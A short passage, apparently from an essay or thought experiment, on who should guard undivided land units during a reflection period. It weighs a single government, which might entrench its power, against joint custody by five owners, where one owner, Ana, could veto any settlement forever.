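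Somebody also has to guard the undivided units while everyone reflects. If the founders give that job to a single government for ten years, it may use the units to secure its power for the next twenty. They could spread the risk by making the five owners joint custodians, so that nobody could settle or sell a unit without the consent of the other four. But then Ana, who is certain that preservation is right, could keep every unit wild for ever by withholding her consent.
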